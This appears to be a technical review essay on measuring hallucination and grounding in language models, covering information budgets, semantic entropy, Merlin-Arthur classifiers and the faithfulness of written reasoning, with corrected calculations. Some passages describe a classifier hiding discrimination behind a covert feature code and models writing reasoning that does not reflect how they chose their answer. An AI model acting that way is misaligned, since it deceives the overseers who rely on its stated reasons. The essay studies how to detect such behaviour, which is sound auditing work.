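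Pass-or-fail decisions depend on the baseline much less, because it usually cancels. The divergence from p₀ keeps growing as a probability rises above p₀, so if p₁ and τ are both above p₀, the inequality holds exactly when p₁ ≥ τ. The audit is then an ordinary threshold on the verifier's confidence with the evidence present, expressed in bits. A lower baseline raises both the required bits and the observed bits, so the decision stays the same. This contradicts the paper's argument that redaction is conservative because a lower baseline raises the required bits and so flags more claims.

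In one of the paper's synthetic tests, with τ at 0.75, the average p₁ was 0.756, 0.728 and 0.841 at three lengths of filler text, and the pass rates were 66%, 0% and 100% respectively. The baseline varied with the method of removal, but no decision changed.

The baseline does matter in two situations. First, if the verifier already believes the claim without the evidence, so that p₀ is above τ, a small further rise may not be enough to pass. This usefully flags citations that add little. Second, the inequality as printed can pass a claim that its own citation refutes, because KL divergence ignores direction. Evidence that cuts a claim's probability from 50% to 2% supplies 0.60 nats, well above the 0.13 nats needed for a target of 75%. An auditor should therefore also require p₁ to be above p₀.

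The researchers compared four ways of removing evidence on a reading-comprehension benchmark, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| What the evaluator removes | Claims passing | Accuracy if passed | Accuracy if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence | 22.8% | 79.8% | 62.1% |
| Cited text, replaced by a marker | 27.4% | 81.2% | 60.4% |
| Cited text, deleted | 29.3% | 82.4% | 59.4% |
| Cited text, masked at the same length | 26.0% | 84.4% | 59.7% |
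| Must pass all four | 21.1% | 83.3% | 61.5% |

Answers that pass the audit are correct more often, by about 20 percentage points, but this is only a correlation. Under the strictest version, one in six passing answers was still wrong, and the audit flagged nearly three-quarters of all the right answers. The paper doesn't report a comparison with the verifier's plain confidence, so we can't tell whether the baseline contributes anything.

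Developers can already add an audit of this kind to coding agents with *Berry*, by leochlon. Berry needs the verifier's token probabilities, so it works with OpenAI-compatible and Gemini interfaces that return them, but not yet with Anthropic's.

### From a budget to the truth

Both probabilities in an information budget come from a model, so the budget measures how much a text shifts the model's probabilities, not whether the text is correct. Suppose a contract gives a buyer ten working days to report a defect, but the retriever returns an outdated draft that says 30. If the draft raises the model's probability for "30 days" from 5% to 90%, it supplies 2.38 nats. The correct contract would also supply 2.38 nats if it raised the probability for "ten days" from 5% to 90%, so no threshold on the budget can separate the two.

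The opposite error also occurs. A model that remembers the right answer from training may assign it a probability of 88% without the document and 90% with it. The document then supplies about 0.002 nats, even though it supports the answer.

Chlon and colleagues also calculate a "risk of hallucination" by solving the inequality for the highest success probability that a budget allows. With a starting probability of 10% and a budget of 2.0 nats, that maximum is 95.1%, which they subtract from 100% to get a risk of 4.9%. But 4.9% is the lowest risk consistent with the budget, and the actual risk could be anything above it. Reporting 4.9% as an estimate assumes that all the information in the budget goes toward making the right answer more likely.

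Longer outputs can also meet an information budget while containing invented claims. *MaxIM* (2026), on training models to keep running summaries, considers a summary that carries all the information needed to predict some target. Adding an invented story to that summary doesn't change its information about the target. A contract summary could therefore state the right deadline, meet any budget for questions about deadlines, and still include an invented penalty clause.

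### Disagreement between repeated answers

Other scores use no evidence at all and look at how much a model's answers vary. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Nature* that semantic entropy can detect some hallucinations, here meaning false statements. The method samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups:

SE = Σ p̂(k) log₂ (1/p̂(k))

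where p̂(k) is the share of answers in group k. If six out of ten answers name one city, three name another and one names a third, semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. If all ten name the same city in different words, it is 0. The score estimates how uncertain the model is about what to say, and no theorem connects that uncertainty to error. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the errors it catches as a subset of hallucinations and notes that it generalises to new questions. That is an empirical finding.

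High semantic entropy can also be harmless. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the size of a criminal jury. Jurisdictions have different rules, so several numbers between 6 and 15 count as correct, and a well-informed model's answers should vary.

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to distinguish a model that is guessing from one whose answers vary because several are valid. The method adds the model's first answer to the prompt and asks the question again. This tends to change the probabilities of the next answer if the model is guessing, but shouldn't if several answers are valid. The score is the mutual information between the two answers, I(A₁; A₂).

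This score has a theorem behind it. Let Q be the model's joint distribution over two answers, and P any distribution in which the two are independent. Then

D(Q ‖ P) = I(A₁; A₂) + D(Q₁ ‖ P₁) + D(Q₂ ‖ P₂)

where Q₁, P₁, Q₂ and P₂ are the distributions of each answer separately. The last two terms can't be negative. If the true distribution treats repeated answers as independent, the mutual information is therefore a lower bound on the model's distance from it. Suppose a model picks one of two cities at random and then repeats its first choice 90% of the time. Its answers share 0.53 bits, so its joint distribution is at least 0.53 bits from the truth.

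High mutual information therefore proves that the model's probabilities are wrong, if the independence assumption holds, but not that any particular answer is false. The model's first answer may have been right, and the value may be high only because the model copies text from its prompt too readily. A low value does not show that the probabilities are accurate, because mutual information gives only a lower bound on their distance from the truth. A model that always gives the same false answer has zero mutual information, but its distance from the truth can be infinite.

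### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy has the same blind spot. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with five answers per question. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. Semantic entropy's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, was 0.58, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Probes on the models' activations scored between 0.77 and 0.92, which suggests that the activations contained readable information about correctness even when the models' answers barely varied.

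TruthfulQA deliberately collects errors that models make with confidence, but Pawar and colleagues found such errors on more ordinary tasks too. They tested 13 detectors on seven datasets with four models. For 39% to 99% of the questions a model got wrong, depending on the dataset, all the sampled answers fell into a single group, which forced semantic entropy to zero. Their results for GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, were as follows.

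| Dataset | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of the best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.670 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.624 | 0.720 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.745 |
| Long regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.725 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.812 |

The last column overstates the detectors' performance because it shows the best detector for each dataset, chosen after the results were known. The datasets are also small, with 30 to 200 questions each, and the best detector's confidence interval always overlapped with that of at least one other detector.

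Part of the failure comes from grouping answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which can put two answers together when they differ only in a digit or a name. On the financial summaries, a variant that uses graded similarity instead of groups scored 0.750, compared with 0.492 for the standard version, so the answers must have differed in ways that the groups hid. Stricter grouping would help with such errors, but not with those that the model repeats exactly.

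Token probabilities can reveal some of the remaining errors. When all the answers fell into one group, token uncertainty was typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of these wrong answers, depending on the dataset, had less token uncertainty than the median right answer. Guo and Li's theory predicts errors of this kind, because a model with limited memory does best by giving some false claims the same confidence as facts.

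Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that many evaluations hide the problem by counting "I'm not sure" as a hallucination. They asked each question in many wordings and divided the wrong answers into three types. In the first, some rewording produces the right answer. In the second, no rewording does, but the model expresses uncertainty at least once. In the third, which they call "confabulation", the model is wrong every time and never expresses uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues used that word in almost the opposite sense, for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

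They then retested 14 published methods on two models. The detectors gave higher scores to questions with admitted uncertainty than to either type of confident error, and had particular trouble with errors that persisted however the question was reworded. Signals from the activations were more informative about those errors than anything in the output. The comparison is slightly unfair to the detectors, because a question counts as admitted uncertainty if any wording draws an admission, even when the model's original answer was confidently wrong and the detector was right to flag it.

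These results limit what an abstention rule based on such scores can achieve. It can filter out answers about which the model is visibly unsure. But as models learn to admit uncertainty themselves, a growing share of the remaining errors will be confident ones, which scores based on variation are least able to detect.

### A faithfulness score from which the document cancels out

Halperin (2025), in *Semantic Faithfulness and Entropy Production Measures to Tame Your LLM Demons*, proposes a score that does take the document into account, at least in its definition. The method sorts the sentences of the document, the question and the answer into topics. Let cᵢ, qⱼ and aⱼ be the shares of each topic in the document, question and answer. A table A describes how the document's topics turn into the answer's, and a table B how they turn into the question's. The method chooses the two tables that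 are as similar as possible:

D_min = the lowest value of Σ cᵢ Aᵢⱼ ln(Aᵢⱼ/Bᵢⱼ), where Σᵢ cᵢ Aᵢⱼ = aⱼ and Σᵢ cᵢ Bᵢⱼ = qⱼ

The score is 1/(1 + D_min), so 1 means perfectly faithful. Halperin calculates D_min with an iterative algorithm, but the log-sum inequality solves the problem directly. For each answer topic j, the terms add up to at least aⱼ ln(aⱼ/qⱼ), so the whole sum is at least D(a ‖ q). Giving every row of A the answer's topic shares, and every row of B the question's, satisfies the constraints and reaches that minimum. Therefore

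D_min = D(a ‖ q)

Once the topics are fixed, the score does not depend on the document. It measures only whether the answer divides its sentences among topics in the same proportions as the question. Suppose a question is split equally between deadlines and penalties. An answer with the same split scores 1 even if every figure in it is wrong, while a correct answer with 90% of its sentences on deadlines scores 0.73. The document can still affect the score indirectly, because its sentences help determine the topics.

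The paper's second score is a lower bound on "entropy production", a measure borrowed from physics of how irreversible the step from document to answer is. To get the bound, the method looks for the reverse process that minimizes this quantity. Bayes' rule always gives a reverse process that satisfies the constraints and makes entropy production exactly zero, so the correct bound is zero for every answer. The positive values in the paper, from 0.076 to 0.771, can't be minima of entropy production as the paper defines it.

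Halperin tested the scores on ten questions about the risk section of one NVIDIA annual report. The faithfulness scores all fell between 0.472 and 0.577. In a separate run, two answers to similar questions scored 0.872 and 0.250, but a language-model judge gave both 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The paper attributes the difference between runs to random initialisation, but the minimum of a convex problem doesn't depend on where the search starts, so either the topics changed or the algorithm failed to converge. Halperin suggests using the score alongside language-model judges, and reports that it sometimes identified worse answers that a judge had rated highly because it missed hallucinations.

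## Certifying that an answer came from the supplied document

Unlike information budgets and uncertainty scores, Merlin-Arthur classifiers put a model through a game, count its mistakes, and convert the error rates into a lower bound on the information in the evidence the model received. Counting the mistakes requires only a test set, so the difficulties lie in converting the error rates into a bound.

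### Three players

The names come from interactive proof systems, a branch of complexity theory in which a powerful prover tries to convince a cautious verifier. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, turned the idea into a classifier with three players, all of them programs:

- Arthur names the class of an input but sees only a small part of it, called a feature, such as a patch of an image or one column of a table. Arthur may also answer "don't know".
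- Merlin chooses a feature that helps Arthur name the right class.
- Morgana chooses a feature that might make Arthur name the wrong class.

Arthur can't tell who chose the feature.

Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can develop a private code. Suppose every image shows either a boat or an island, and all of them contain both sea and sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, although neither sea nor sky distinguishes boats from islands. Morgana breaks the code by sending a patch of sky from a picture of a boat, which Arthur would mistake for an island. To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, and Merlin then has to send part of the boat or the island.

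The testers measure completeness, which is how often Arthur names the right class from Merlin's feature, and soundness, which is how often Morgana fails to make Arthur name the wrong one. An answer of "don't know" from Arthur lowers completeness but not soundness. The theorem uses the rates for whichever class does worse. Let ε_c and ε_s be the amounts by which completeness and soundness fall short of 100%.

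### From error rates to bits

The theorem first bounds a quantity called precision. Merlin picks a feature from an input, and precision is the share of all inputs containing that feature that belong to the same class as the original, averaged over Merlin's choices.

Suppose there are 100 photographs of cats and 100 of dogs, and both error rates are 10%. Merlin convinces Arthur on 90 cats, so at least 90 cats contain a feature that Arthur accepts as proof of a cat. Morgana fools Arthur on 10 dogs. If Morgana finds such a feature whenever a photograph contains one, only 10 dogs do. Cats therefore make up 90% of the 100 photographs with an accepted cat feature. Up to 10% of the time, Merlin also sends features that Arthur doesn't accept, and we can't infer anything about those from the error rates. The theorem therefore subtracts another 10 points, which leaves 80%.

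For two equally common classes, the general form is

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − r ε_s / (1 − ε_c + r ε_s), with r = κ/α

The cats and dogs correspond to r = 1. Wäldchen and colleagues then convert precision into information:

average information ≥ 1 − h(precision) bits

If 80% of the photographs with a given feature show cats, the remaining uncertainty about the class is h(0.8), or 0.72 bits. Precision varies between features, which can only lower the average uncertainty. For example, two features with precisions of 100% and 60% also average 80%, but they leave 0 and 0.97 bits of uncertainty, an average of 0.49 bits. With error rates of 10% on each side, the certified information is therefore 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. It rises to 0.53 bits with rates of 5% and 0.86 bits with rates of 1%.

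Here, "information" means the drop in uncertainty about the class once someone knows that an input contains the feature. Ordinary mutual information also averages over the inputs that lack the feature. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla et al., 2026) restates the inequality with ordinary mutual information, treating the feature's presence or absence as a variable, and that version is false. Suppose each feature occurs in one image in 1,000 and always indicates the class. Precision is 100%, so the restated inequality guarantees 1 bit, but learning whether a random image contains the feature gives only about 0.001 bits about its class.

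Precision also means little when features rarely recur, as with long passages of text. A passage that occurs in only one document has a precision of 100% regardless of its content, because no document with a different label contains it. As with network activations, anything that identifies the input also determines its label. Small patches of handwritten digits avoid this problem because they can recur across images. Wäldchen and colleagues found one patch of a "4" in 13 different images, all of them fours.

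### Rare errors and uninformative features

In r = κ/α, κ is the asymmetric feature correlation, which describes how much more concentrated a set of features is in one class than in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues explain it with 14 images of fish and fruit. Neither κ nor α is an error rate, and the test doesn't measure either of them.

| Class | Images |
|---|---|
| One fish or many fruit | Six images with one fish each, and one image with all six fruit |
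| One fruit or many fish | Six images with one fruit each, and one image with all six fish |

Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever the image contains one. Arthur accepts fish as proof of the first class and fruit as proof of the second, and is right on 12 of the 14 images. Morgana can fool Arthur only on the two crowded images, so both error rates are one in seven. Yet each fish appears in exactly two images, alone in one and in a crowd in the other, and the two images belong to different classes. Knowing that an image contains a particular fish therefore gives 0 bits of information about its class.

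The mistakes are rare because Morgana can cause them in only one image of each class. Among the images that contain fish, a given fish appears in one in six images of the first class and in all of the second, so κ is 6. With 19 fish and 19 fruit, κ is 19 and both error rates fall to 5%. Someone who assumed that κ was 1 would then certify 0.53 bits, although the true value is still 0. With the correct κ, the formula gives a precision of at least 45%, which is too low to certify any information.

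The other term, α, compares Morgana's skill with Merlin's. It is the rate at which Morgana fools Arthur on inputs of the wrong class that contain one of Merlin's winning features, divided by Merlin's success rate on inputs of the right class that contain one. If Morgana is half as successful, α is 0.5, and the measured soundness error must be doubled.

With error rates of 5% on both sides, the certificate depends heavily on the ratio of the two terms.

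| κ/α | Minimum precision | Certified information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 5 | 74% | 0.18 bits |
| 10 | 61% | 0.03 bits |
| 16 | 49% | none |

Lower error rates tolerate more. At 1% on both sides, the certificate reaches zero only when κ/α is about 95.

Nobody has a practical way to measure κ on a complex dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the number of features in one input, but this bound is rarely useful because each possible selection counts as a feature. If a document has 40 sentences and Merlin keeps 16, there are about 63 billion possible selections. They assume that κ and α are of constant order, and conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find a feature set with a high κ even if the dataset has one. Turan and colleagues say that neither term can be estimated from data in general, and they use the theory to motivate their method, not to calculate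 a certificate.

A second theorem does not depend on κ. If Arthur and Morgana both play perfectly and Arthur fails on only 5% of inputs, then Merlin's features completely determine the class on some subset containing at least 95% of the inputs. In the fish example, that subset is the 12 images with a single item. But removing a few inputs can raise a feature's information about the class from 0 bits to 1 bit, so the theorem doesn't support a claim about the full dataset.

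### What the guarantee excluded in small tests

On small problems, the approach excluded a kind of deception that other explanation methods miss. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier on census records to accept only men, and penalised Merlin for showing Arthur the sex column. When they ignored soundness, Merlin instead showed the education column for men and the working-hours column for women. Arthur still discriminated by sex, but an auditor looking at the columns would have seen only education and working hours.

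Training for soundness of at least 90% stopped this code from working, because Morgana could send the same two columns the other way round. With a moderate penalty, Merlin went back to showing the column for sex. With a heavy penalty, Merlin hid it, but Arthur's accuracy fell to about 45%, so the discrimination ended too.

The researchers had removed the columns for marital status and family relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. When they kept those columns, Merlin used them to signal sex. The game can detect a code that has no basis in the data, but it can't establish whether a real correlation is an acceptable reason.

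Tables also allow a perfect Morgana. With 14 columns, an auditor can try all 3,432 ways to choose seven. Images require approximate searches. In tests on two pairs of handwritten digits, the formula's lower bound always stayed below the measured precision. The bound was close for large features and very loose for small ones. This supports the assumption about κ and α for those digits, but is only weak evidence about contracts.

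### The game with a language model

Deiseroth, Höth, Kersting and Parcalabescu adapted the game to retrieval in *Bounding Hallucinations*, which they posted in December 2025 and revised in January 2026. Arthur is now a language model that receives a question and a document. Merlin and Morgana are fixed procedures that hide sentences in the document from Arthur.

1. Hide one sentence at a time, and record how likely the model then is to give the right answer, a wrong answer or a refusal.
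2. For Merlin's version, hide the 60% of sentences whose removal leaves the right answer most likely.
3. For Morgana's version, hide the 60% whose removal makes a wrong answer most likely.

The procedures hide a sentence by blocking the model's attention to it, so no placeholder could reveal the gap. Training then uses the original document, Merlin's version and Morgana's version together. On Morgana's version, training rewards either the right answer or a refusal, because some of the evidence may have survived.

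Merlin-Arthur training was compared with ordinary fine-tuning on three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and three question-answering benchmarks. The clearest improvement was on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages and always have an answer. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 44–61% to 80–84% but lowered soundness from 35–51% to 24–28%, because the models learned to answer whether or not the evidence was there. Merlin-Arthur training reached 83–86% accuracy and 90–92% soundness.

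On SQuAD, which includes unanswerable questions, soundness was 78–84% after ordinary fine-tuning and 96–98% after Merlin-Arthur training. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, soundness stayed at 91% for one model and fell for the other two, from 95% to 93% and from 92% to 85%.

The paper counts only wrong answers on Morgana's version as failures of soundness. This follows the original theorem, in which Arthur knows nothing about the input except the feature. A language model also has the question and its own memory. A model that has memorised every answer is right on both versions of every document, so its completeness and soundness are 100%, and the formula certifies a full bit even though the model used no document. Models often remember the answers to questions like TriviaQA's, so high soundness there is weak evidence of grounding.

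Counting the question as part of the feature would make the theorem's premise hold again. But the bound would then cover the information in the question and the document together, and a question usually determines its own answer.

Parcalabescu's 2026 account for the company Aleph Alpha closes this measurement gap by counting only a refusal as a success on Morgana's version. It reports newer results for four models with up to 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks. Wrong answers on documents with insufficient evidence fell by 18 to 20 percentage points relative to ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on the original documents did not change.

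### Printed scores that do not match the error rates

The paper reports its certificate as an "explained information fraction", which is the certified bits divided by the information the model's answers carry about the right answers. This ratio depends on accuracy and can exceed 1, so the main results use a conditional version that covers only the questions the model answers correctly from the original document and sets the denominator to 1 bit. With κ and α also set to 1, the score should follow directly from completeness and soundness.

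For example, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model had completeness of 98% and soundness of 89% on SQuAD before any fine-tuning. These rates give a precision of at least 0.98 − 0.11/1.09, or 88%, and a certificate of 0.47 bits, but the paper prints a certificate of 0. The next table shows each printed score for SQuAD and TriviaQA, followed in brackets by the score that the printed error rates imply.

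| Model and benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Merlin-Arthur training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, SQuAD | 0 (0.47) | 0.34 (0.39) | 0.62 (0.72) |
| Llama 3B, SQuAD | 0 (0.35) | 0.39 (0.29) | 0.59 (0.67) |
| Qwen 4B, SQuAD | 0 (0.51) | 0.45 (0.39) | 0.58 (0.63) |
| Llama 1B, TriviaQA | 0 (0.68) | 0.03 (0.55) | 0.29 (0.55) |
| Llama 3B, TriviaQA | 0 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.64) | 0.61 (0.65) |
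| Qwen 4B, TriviaQA | 0 (0.52) | 0.17 (0.55) | 0.55 (0.44) |

Rounding can't explain these differences. In the fourth row, the two kinds of training have identical printed error rates but scores of 0.03 and 0.29. The column is presented as the conditional score, but the zeros would make sense if the scores for untuned models covered all questions, because those models answered only 27% to 48% correctly on these two benchmarks. On HotpotQA, the zeros for untuned and ordinarily fine-tuned models roughly follow from the error rates.

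The corrected figures change some of the paper's conclusions. Merlin-Arthur training still clearly beats ordinary fine-tuning on SQuAD and HotpotQA. On TriviaQA it makes no real difference for the Llama models and lowers the certificate for Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on SQuAD lowers the certificate relative to the untuned model, although the printed scores show a large increase.

The conditional score also covers different questions for each model. For the small Llama model on SQuAD, it covers 31% of questions before training and 72% afterwards. A user doesn't know in advance which questions the model will get right, so they can't tell which answers the score applies to.

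### Which variable holds the one bit

Parcalabescu says that the conditional score has a budget of one bit "by construction". The method marks each free-text answer as correct or incorrect, which gives a two-way outcome. But the conditional score keeps only questions that the model answers correctly from the original document, so the mark on that document is always "correct" and has 0 bits of entropy. The identity of the right answer doesn't hold exactly one bit either, unless there are two equally likely answers, and a contract might set many deadlines other than "ten working days".

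One variable does hold exactly one bit. If the tester tosses a coin to decide whether the model receives Merlin's or Morgana's version, the result of the toss has 1 bit of entropy. The model's response carries information about it, because the model should answer on heads and refuse on tails. With the stricter definition of soundness, someone who sees only whether the model answered can guess the toss with an error rate of at most (ε_c + ε_s)/2. Fano's inequality then certifies at least

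1 − h((ε_c + ε_s)/2) bits

With error rates of 10% on each side, this is 0.53 bits, nearly twice what the Merlin-Arthur formula gives. It needs no assumption about κ or α because the tester controls the variable, as with the randomised contract clauses.

This certificate supports only the narrower claim that the model's decision to answer depends on whether the evidence is present. A model could check whether the document settles the question, then answer from memory. Changing what the clause says and seeing whether the answer changes to match would detect this, but removing the clause would not.

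The account reports scores of 0.55 to 0.6 in five of six settings. A score of 0.55 is another way of writing an effective error rate of about 9%. It does not measure how much of an answer's content, or how many of the answers, came from the retrieved context. The scores therefore do not support the account's conclusion that "more than half of what it is doing" on those questions provably comes from that context.

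### A weak adversary

According to the account, the certificate is "only pessimistic" if Morgana is a poor adversary. Under the stricter definition, this is true of one kind of weakness, where Morgana leaves the deciding sentence in place. The model reads that sentence and answers correctly, but the test counts the answer as a failure, so the model looks less grounded than it is.

Conversely, the certificate is too high when Morgana removes the evidence but doesn't leave the text that would mislead the model. Suppose Morgana hides an entire contract, and the model always refuses to answer. Soundness is then 100%, and with 95% completeness the formula gives a certificate of 0.71 bits. A better adversary would hide only the deadline and leave the rule that notices must be in writing. If that fooled the model 30% of the time, the certificate would be 0.13 bits.

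The original theorem accounts for this through α. Suppose a weak Morgana finds only one in six of the selections that would fool the model, so the measured soundness error is 5% instead of 30%. Dividing the 5% by the correct α of 1/6 recovers the 30% and gives 0.13 bits again. Setting α to 1 gives 0.53 bits, which is too high. A weak Merlin, by contrast, makes the certificate pessimistic. Wäldchen and colleagues observed this when they paired a Merlin that had to learn from training images with a Morgana that could search the test images directly.

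Hiding sentences one at a time is a plausible weakness. If a contract states the deadline twice, hiding either sentence leaves the other, so neither seems important. But Parcalabescu reports that the selections closely matched those from an exhaustive search. This is a better argument than the claim about pessimism because it bears directly on α. It still applies only to documents short enough to search exhaustively, and only to the sentences in the document, not to other text that might mislead the model.

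Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that outside auditors test a company's hiring software with their own adversary, Morgana, and note that this works only if that Morgana is computationally as powerful as the company's Merlin. A vendor that supplies both Merlin and Morgana has little reason to look hard for a better Morgana.

### Shortcuts that the data share

Soundness can be perfect because the test data contain nothing that would expose a shortcut. Suppose grey cubes appear in every image of one class and never in the other. A grey cube then has a precision of 100%, and Morgana can't find one in the wrong class. The certificate of 1 bit is correct for that dataset. If grey cubes become equally common in both classes, the same feature provides 0 bits of information about the class, and the old certificate doesn't apply to the new images.

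Turan and colleagues' classifiers are in this situation. Their method converts an image into concepts, such as the shape, size and material of each object, and then runs the game on these concepts instead of pixels. On two sets of synthetic images without shortcuts, soundness was 100% and completeness was 98.9% and 97.9%.

In separate runs, the training images contained shortcuts and the test images were versions of the same images without them. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 94.2% on one set and from 98.4% to 92.2% on the other. On the first set, a comparable classifier trained without the game did slightly better, at 95.0%. These runs show that training against Morgana doesn't remove a shortcut that the whole training set shares. They don't show a perfect certificate failing, because the paper doesn't list soundness for them. Morgana needs at least a few training images without the shortcut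 to use as counterexamples. When about 1% of the training images lacked it, accuracy on the clean images rose to 97.1%, compared with 94.8% without the game.

Parcalabescu claims more for the game. The example is a classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and has learned to recognise grass. Morgana is supposed to fix this by showing that the background alone isn't enough. However, the procedure ranks the parts of an input by how much the model relies on them. If the model relies on grass, Merlin shows it only the grass and Morgana shows it only the cow. Training would then reward the model for answering from the grass and for refusing to answer when it sees only the cow.

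The certificate would not reveal this. Detecting it requires human annotations of where the evidence is, which the paper uses as a separate check. After Merlin-Arthur training, Merlin's versions of the documents kept more of the annotated evidence than before, so the training did not entrench shortcuts on those benchmarks.

### What removing the evidence shows without the bound

Most of the useful findings here come from removing evidence and measuring how the model responds. For example, before Merlin-Arthur training, the probability of the right answer rose again when Morgana had hidden nearly the whole document, which suggests that the models fell back on memory. The rise disappeared after training, and interpreting that result doesn't require a theorem.

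*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial retrieval systems on questions whose answers were missing from their documents. Gemini answered in 53 of 54 trials, OpenAI's system in 12 and CustomGPT.ai in 9. On ordinary questions, Gemini gave 70 wrong answers out of 3,000 and CustomGPT.ai gave 64, so a normal accuracy test would have found almost no difference between the two. A buyer can use the 53-of-54 rate directly, and converting it into bits would add assumptions about κ and α without adding evidence.

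Aleph Alpha's similar test on German administrative law contains 100 questions about whether a hydrogen pipeline project met particular legal conditions. The case file does not settle 22 of them. After Merlin-Arthur training, the company's 30-billion-parameter model identified 20 of the 22 as unsettled, compared with 11 for the same model trained on the same data without the game. In August 2026, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each identified 16, and Claude Opus 5 identified 6.

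Comparing the two versions of the company's model gives good evidence for the training method, especially since neither had trained on this task. The lead over 16 is too small to mean much with 22 questions from one project, each asked once. The trained model's caution also lowered its accuracy. It gave only 5 wrong verdicts and Opus 4.8 gave 15, yet Opus 4.8 was the most accurate system overall, so the trained model must have refused to answer at least 10 of the 78 questions that the file did settle.

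The legal test needed neither Morgana nor a certificate, because the evidence was already missing. The information bound adds to such counts a single scale for combining two error rates and a claim about how informative the evidence is. For tables with a few columns, an auditor can search every selection, and the claim rules out the kind of private code that hid discrimination in the census test. For free text, the claim depends on κ, which nobody has measured, and on an adversary that the vendor usually supplies.

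## Whether written reasoning carries the information behind the answer

Removing a document shows whether an answer depends on it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who rely on that reasoning need to know whether the answer depends on it too. Four papers from 2026 use mutual information to study this question. Their theorems are mostly sound, but the quantities the papers measure differ from those in the theorems, sometimes greatly.

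### Three conditions for faithful reasoning

Let C be the whole prompt, R the written reasoning and A the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* gives names to the three conditions described earlier:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning settles the answer, so H(A | R) is low.
- Completeness: the prompt adds little about the answer to someone who has the reasoning, so I(C; A | R) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

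The paper calls these properties logically independent, which is nearly right. The table shows four imaginary models that answer yes-or-no questions. Each model's reasoning favours "yes" as often as "no".

| Model | H(A given R) | I(C; A given R) | Effect of reversing the reasoning's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks its answer from the prompt, then writes reasoning to match | 0 bits | 0 bits | None |
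| Answers "yes" only if its reasoning and an unmentioned hint both favour "yes" | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | Half the answers change |
| Follows its reasoning, but half the time this ends in "unclear" and the model picks at random | 0.5 bits | 0 bits | Every answer with a clear conclusion changes |
| Ignores everything and picks at random | 1 bit | 0 bits | None |

The reasoning of the model that picks its answer beforehand is sufficient and complete but not necessary. The reasoning of the model with the hint is necessary but neither sufficient nor complete. The reasoning of the model that is sometimes unclear is necessary and complete, but it often doesn't settle the answer.

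The one exception to independence is that reasoning which fully determines the answer is always complete. I(C; A | R) equals H(A | R) − H(A | C, R), so it can't exceed H(A | R), which is zero when R determines A.

Testing whether the written reasoning is necessary to the answer requires editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Transcripts alone are not enough, because a model that picks its answer beforehand can produce the same transcript as one that derives its answer from the reasoning. Distinguishing a model that reads its documents from one that recites them from memory also required an intervention.

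The result also depends on how the reasoning is edited. *CASE* tested Llama-3.1-8B on easy science questions, scoring it from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the answer depends more on the reasoning. The model scored 0.96 when its reasoning was replaced with an argument for a different answer, but 0.04 when it was replaced with dots. The model follows reasoning it is given, but can usually reach its original answer without any.

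### What attention masks and gradients measure

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* measures sufficiency by giving the reasoning to a separate model and calculating the entropy of that model's answer. The entropy reflects how confident the separate model is, not whether it predicts the original model's answer. If the reasoning supports B but an unmentioned hint leads the original model to answer D, the separate model may be certain of B. The entropy is then close to zero even though the reasoning did not determine the original model's answer.

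The paper measures the other two conditions by blocking parts of the model's attention. KL-DE is the divergence between the model's normal answer probabilities and its probabilities when the answer tokens can't attend to the prompt. KL-Nec is the same comparison when the answer tokens can't attend to the reasoning.

KL-DE is close to I(C; A | R) but not equal to it. The answer tokens can't attend to the prompt directly, but the model computed the reasoning's activations with access to the prompt, so they can carry a hint that the text omits. Nikolaou and colleagues found that activations normally identify the whole prompt. KL-DE could therefore be zero even when the text leaves out the hint that decided the answer.

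A claim that the written reasoning is complete needs an upper bound on I(C; A | R), the information the prompt C gives about the answer A beyond what the reasoning R already gives. To get one, we can give a fresh copy of the model the reasoning without the prompt. The average KL divergence of the original model's answer probabilities from the copy's is an upper bound on I(C; A | R). For example, if there are two possible answers, and the original model always gives its preferred answer 95% probability while the copy gives that answer 90%, the prompt adds at most 0.024 bits.

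The paper also uses gradients, which measure how much a small change to each token would affect the model's loss on its answer. It uses the prompt's share of the total gradient to measure shortcuts and the reasoning's share to measure necessity. These shares depend on the lengths of the prompt and the reasoning. If every token matters equally and the prompt has 100 tokens, lengthening the reasoning from 100 to 900 tokens raises its share from 50% to 90%.

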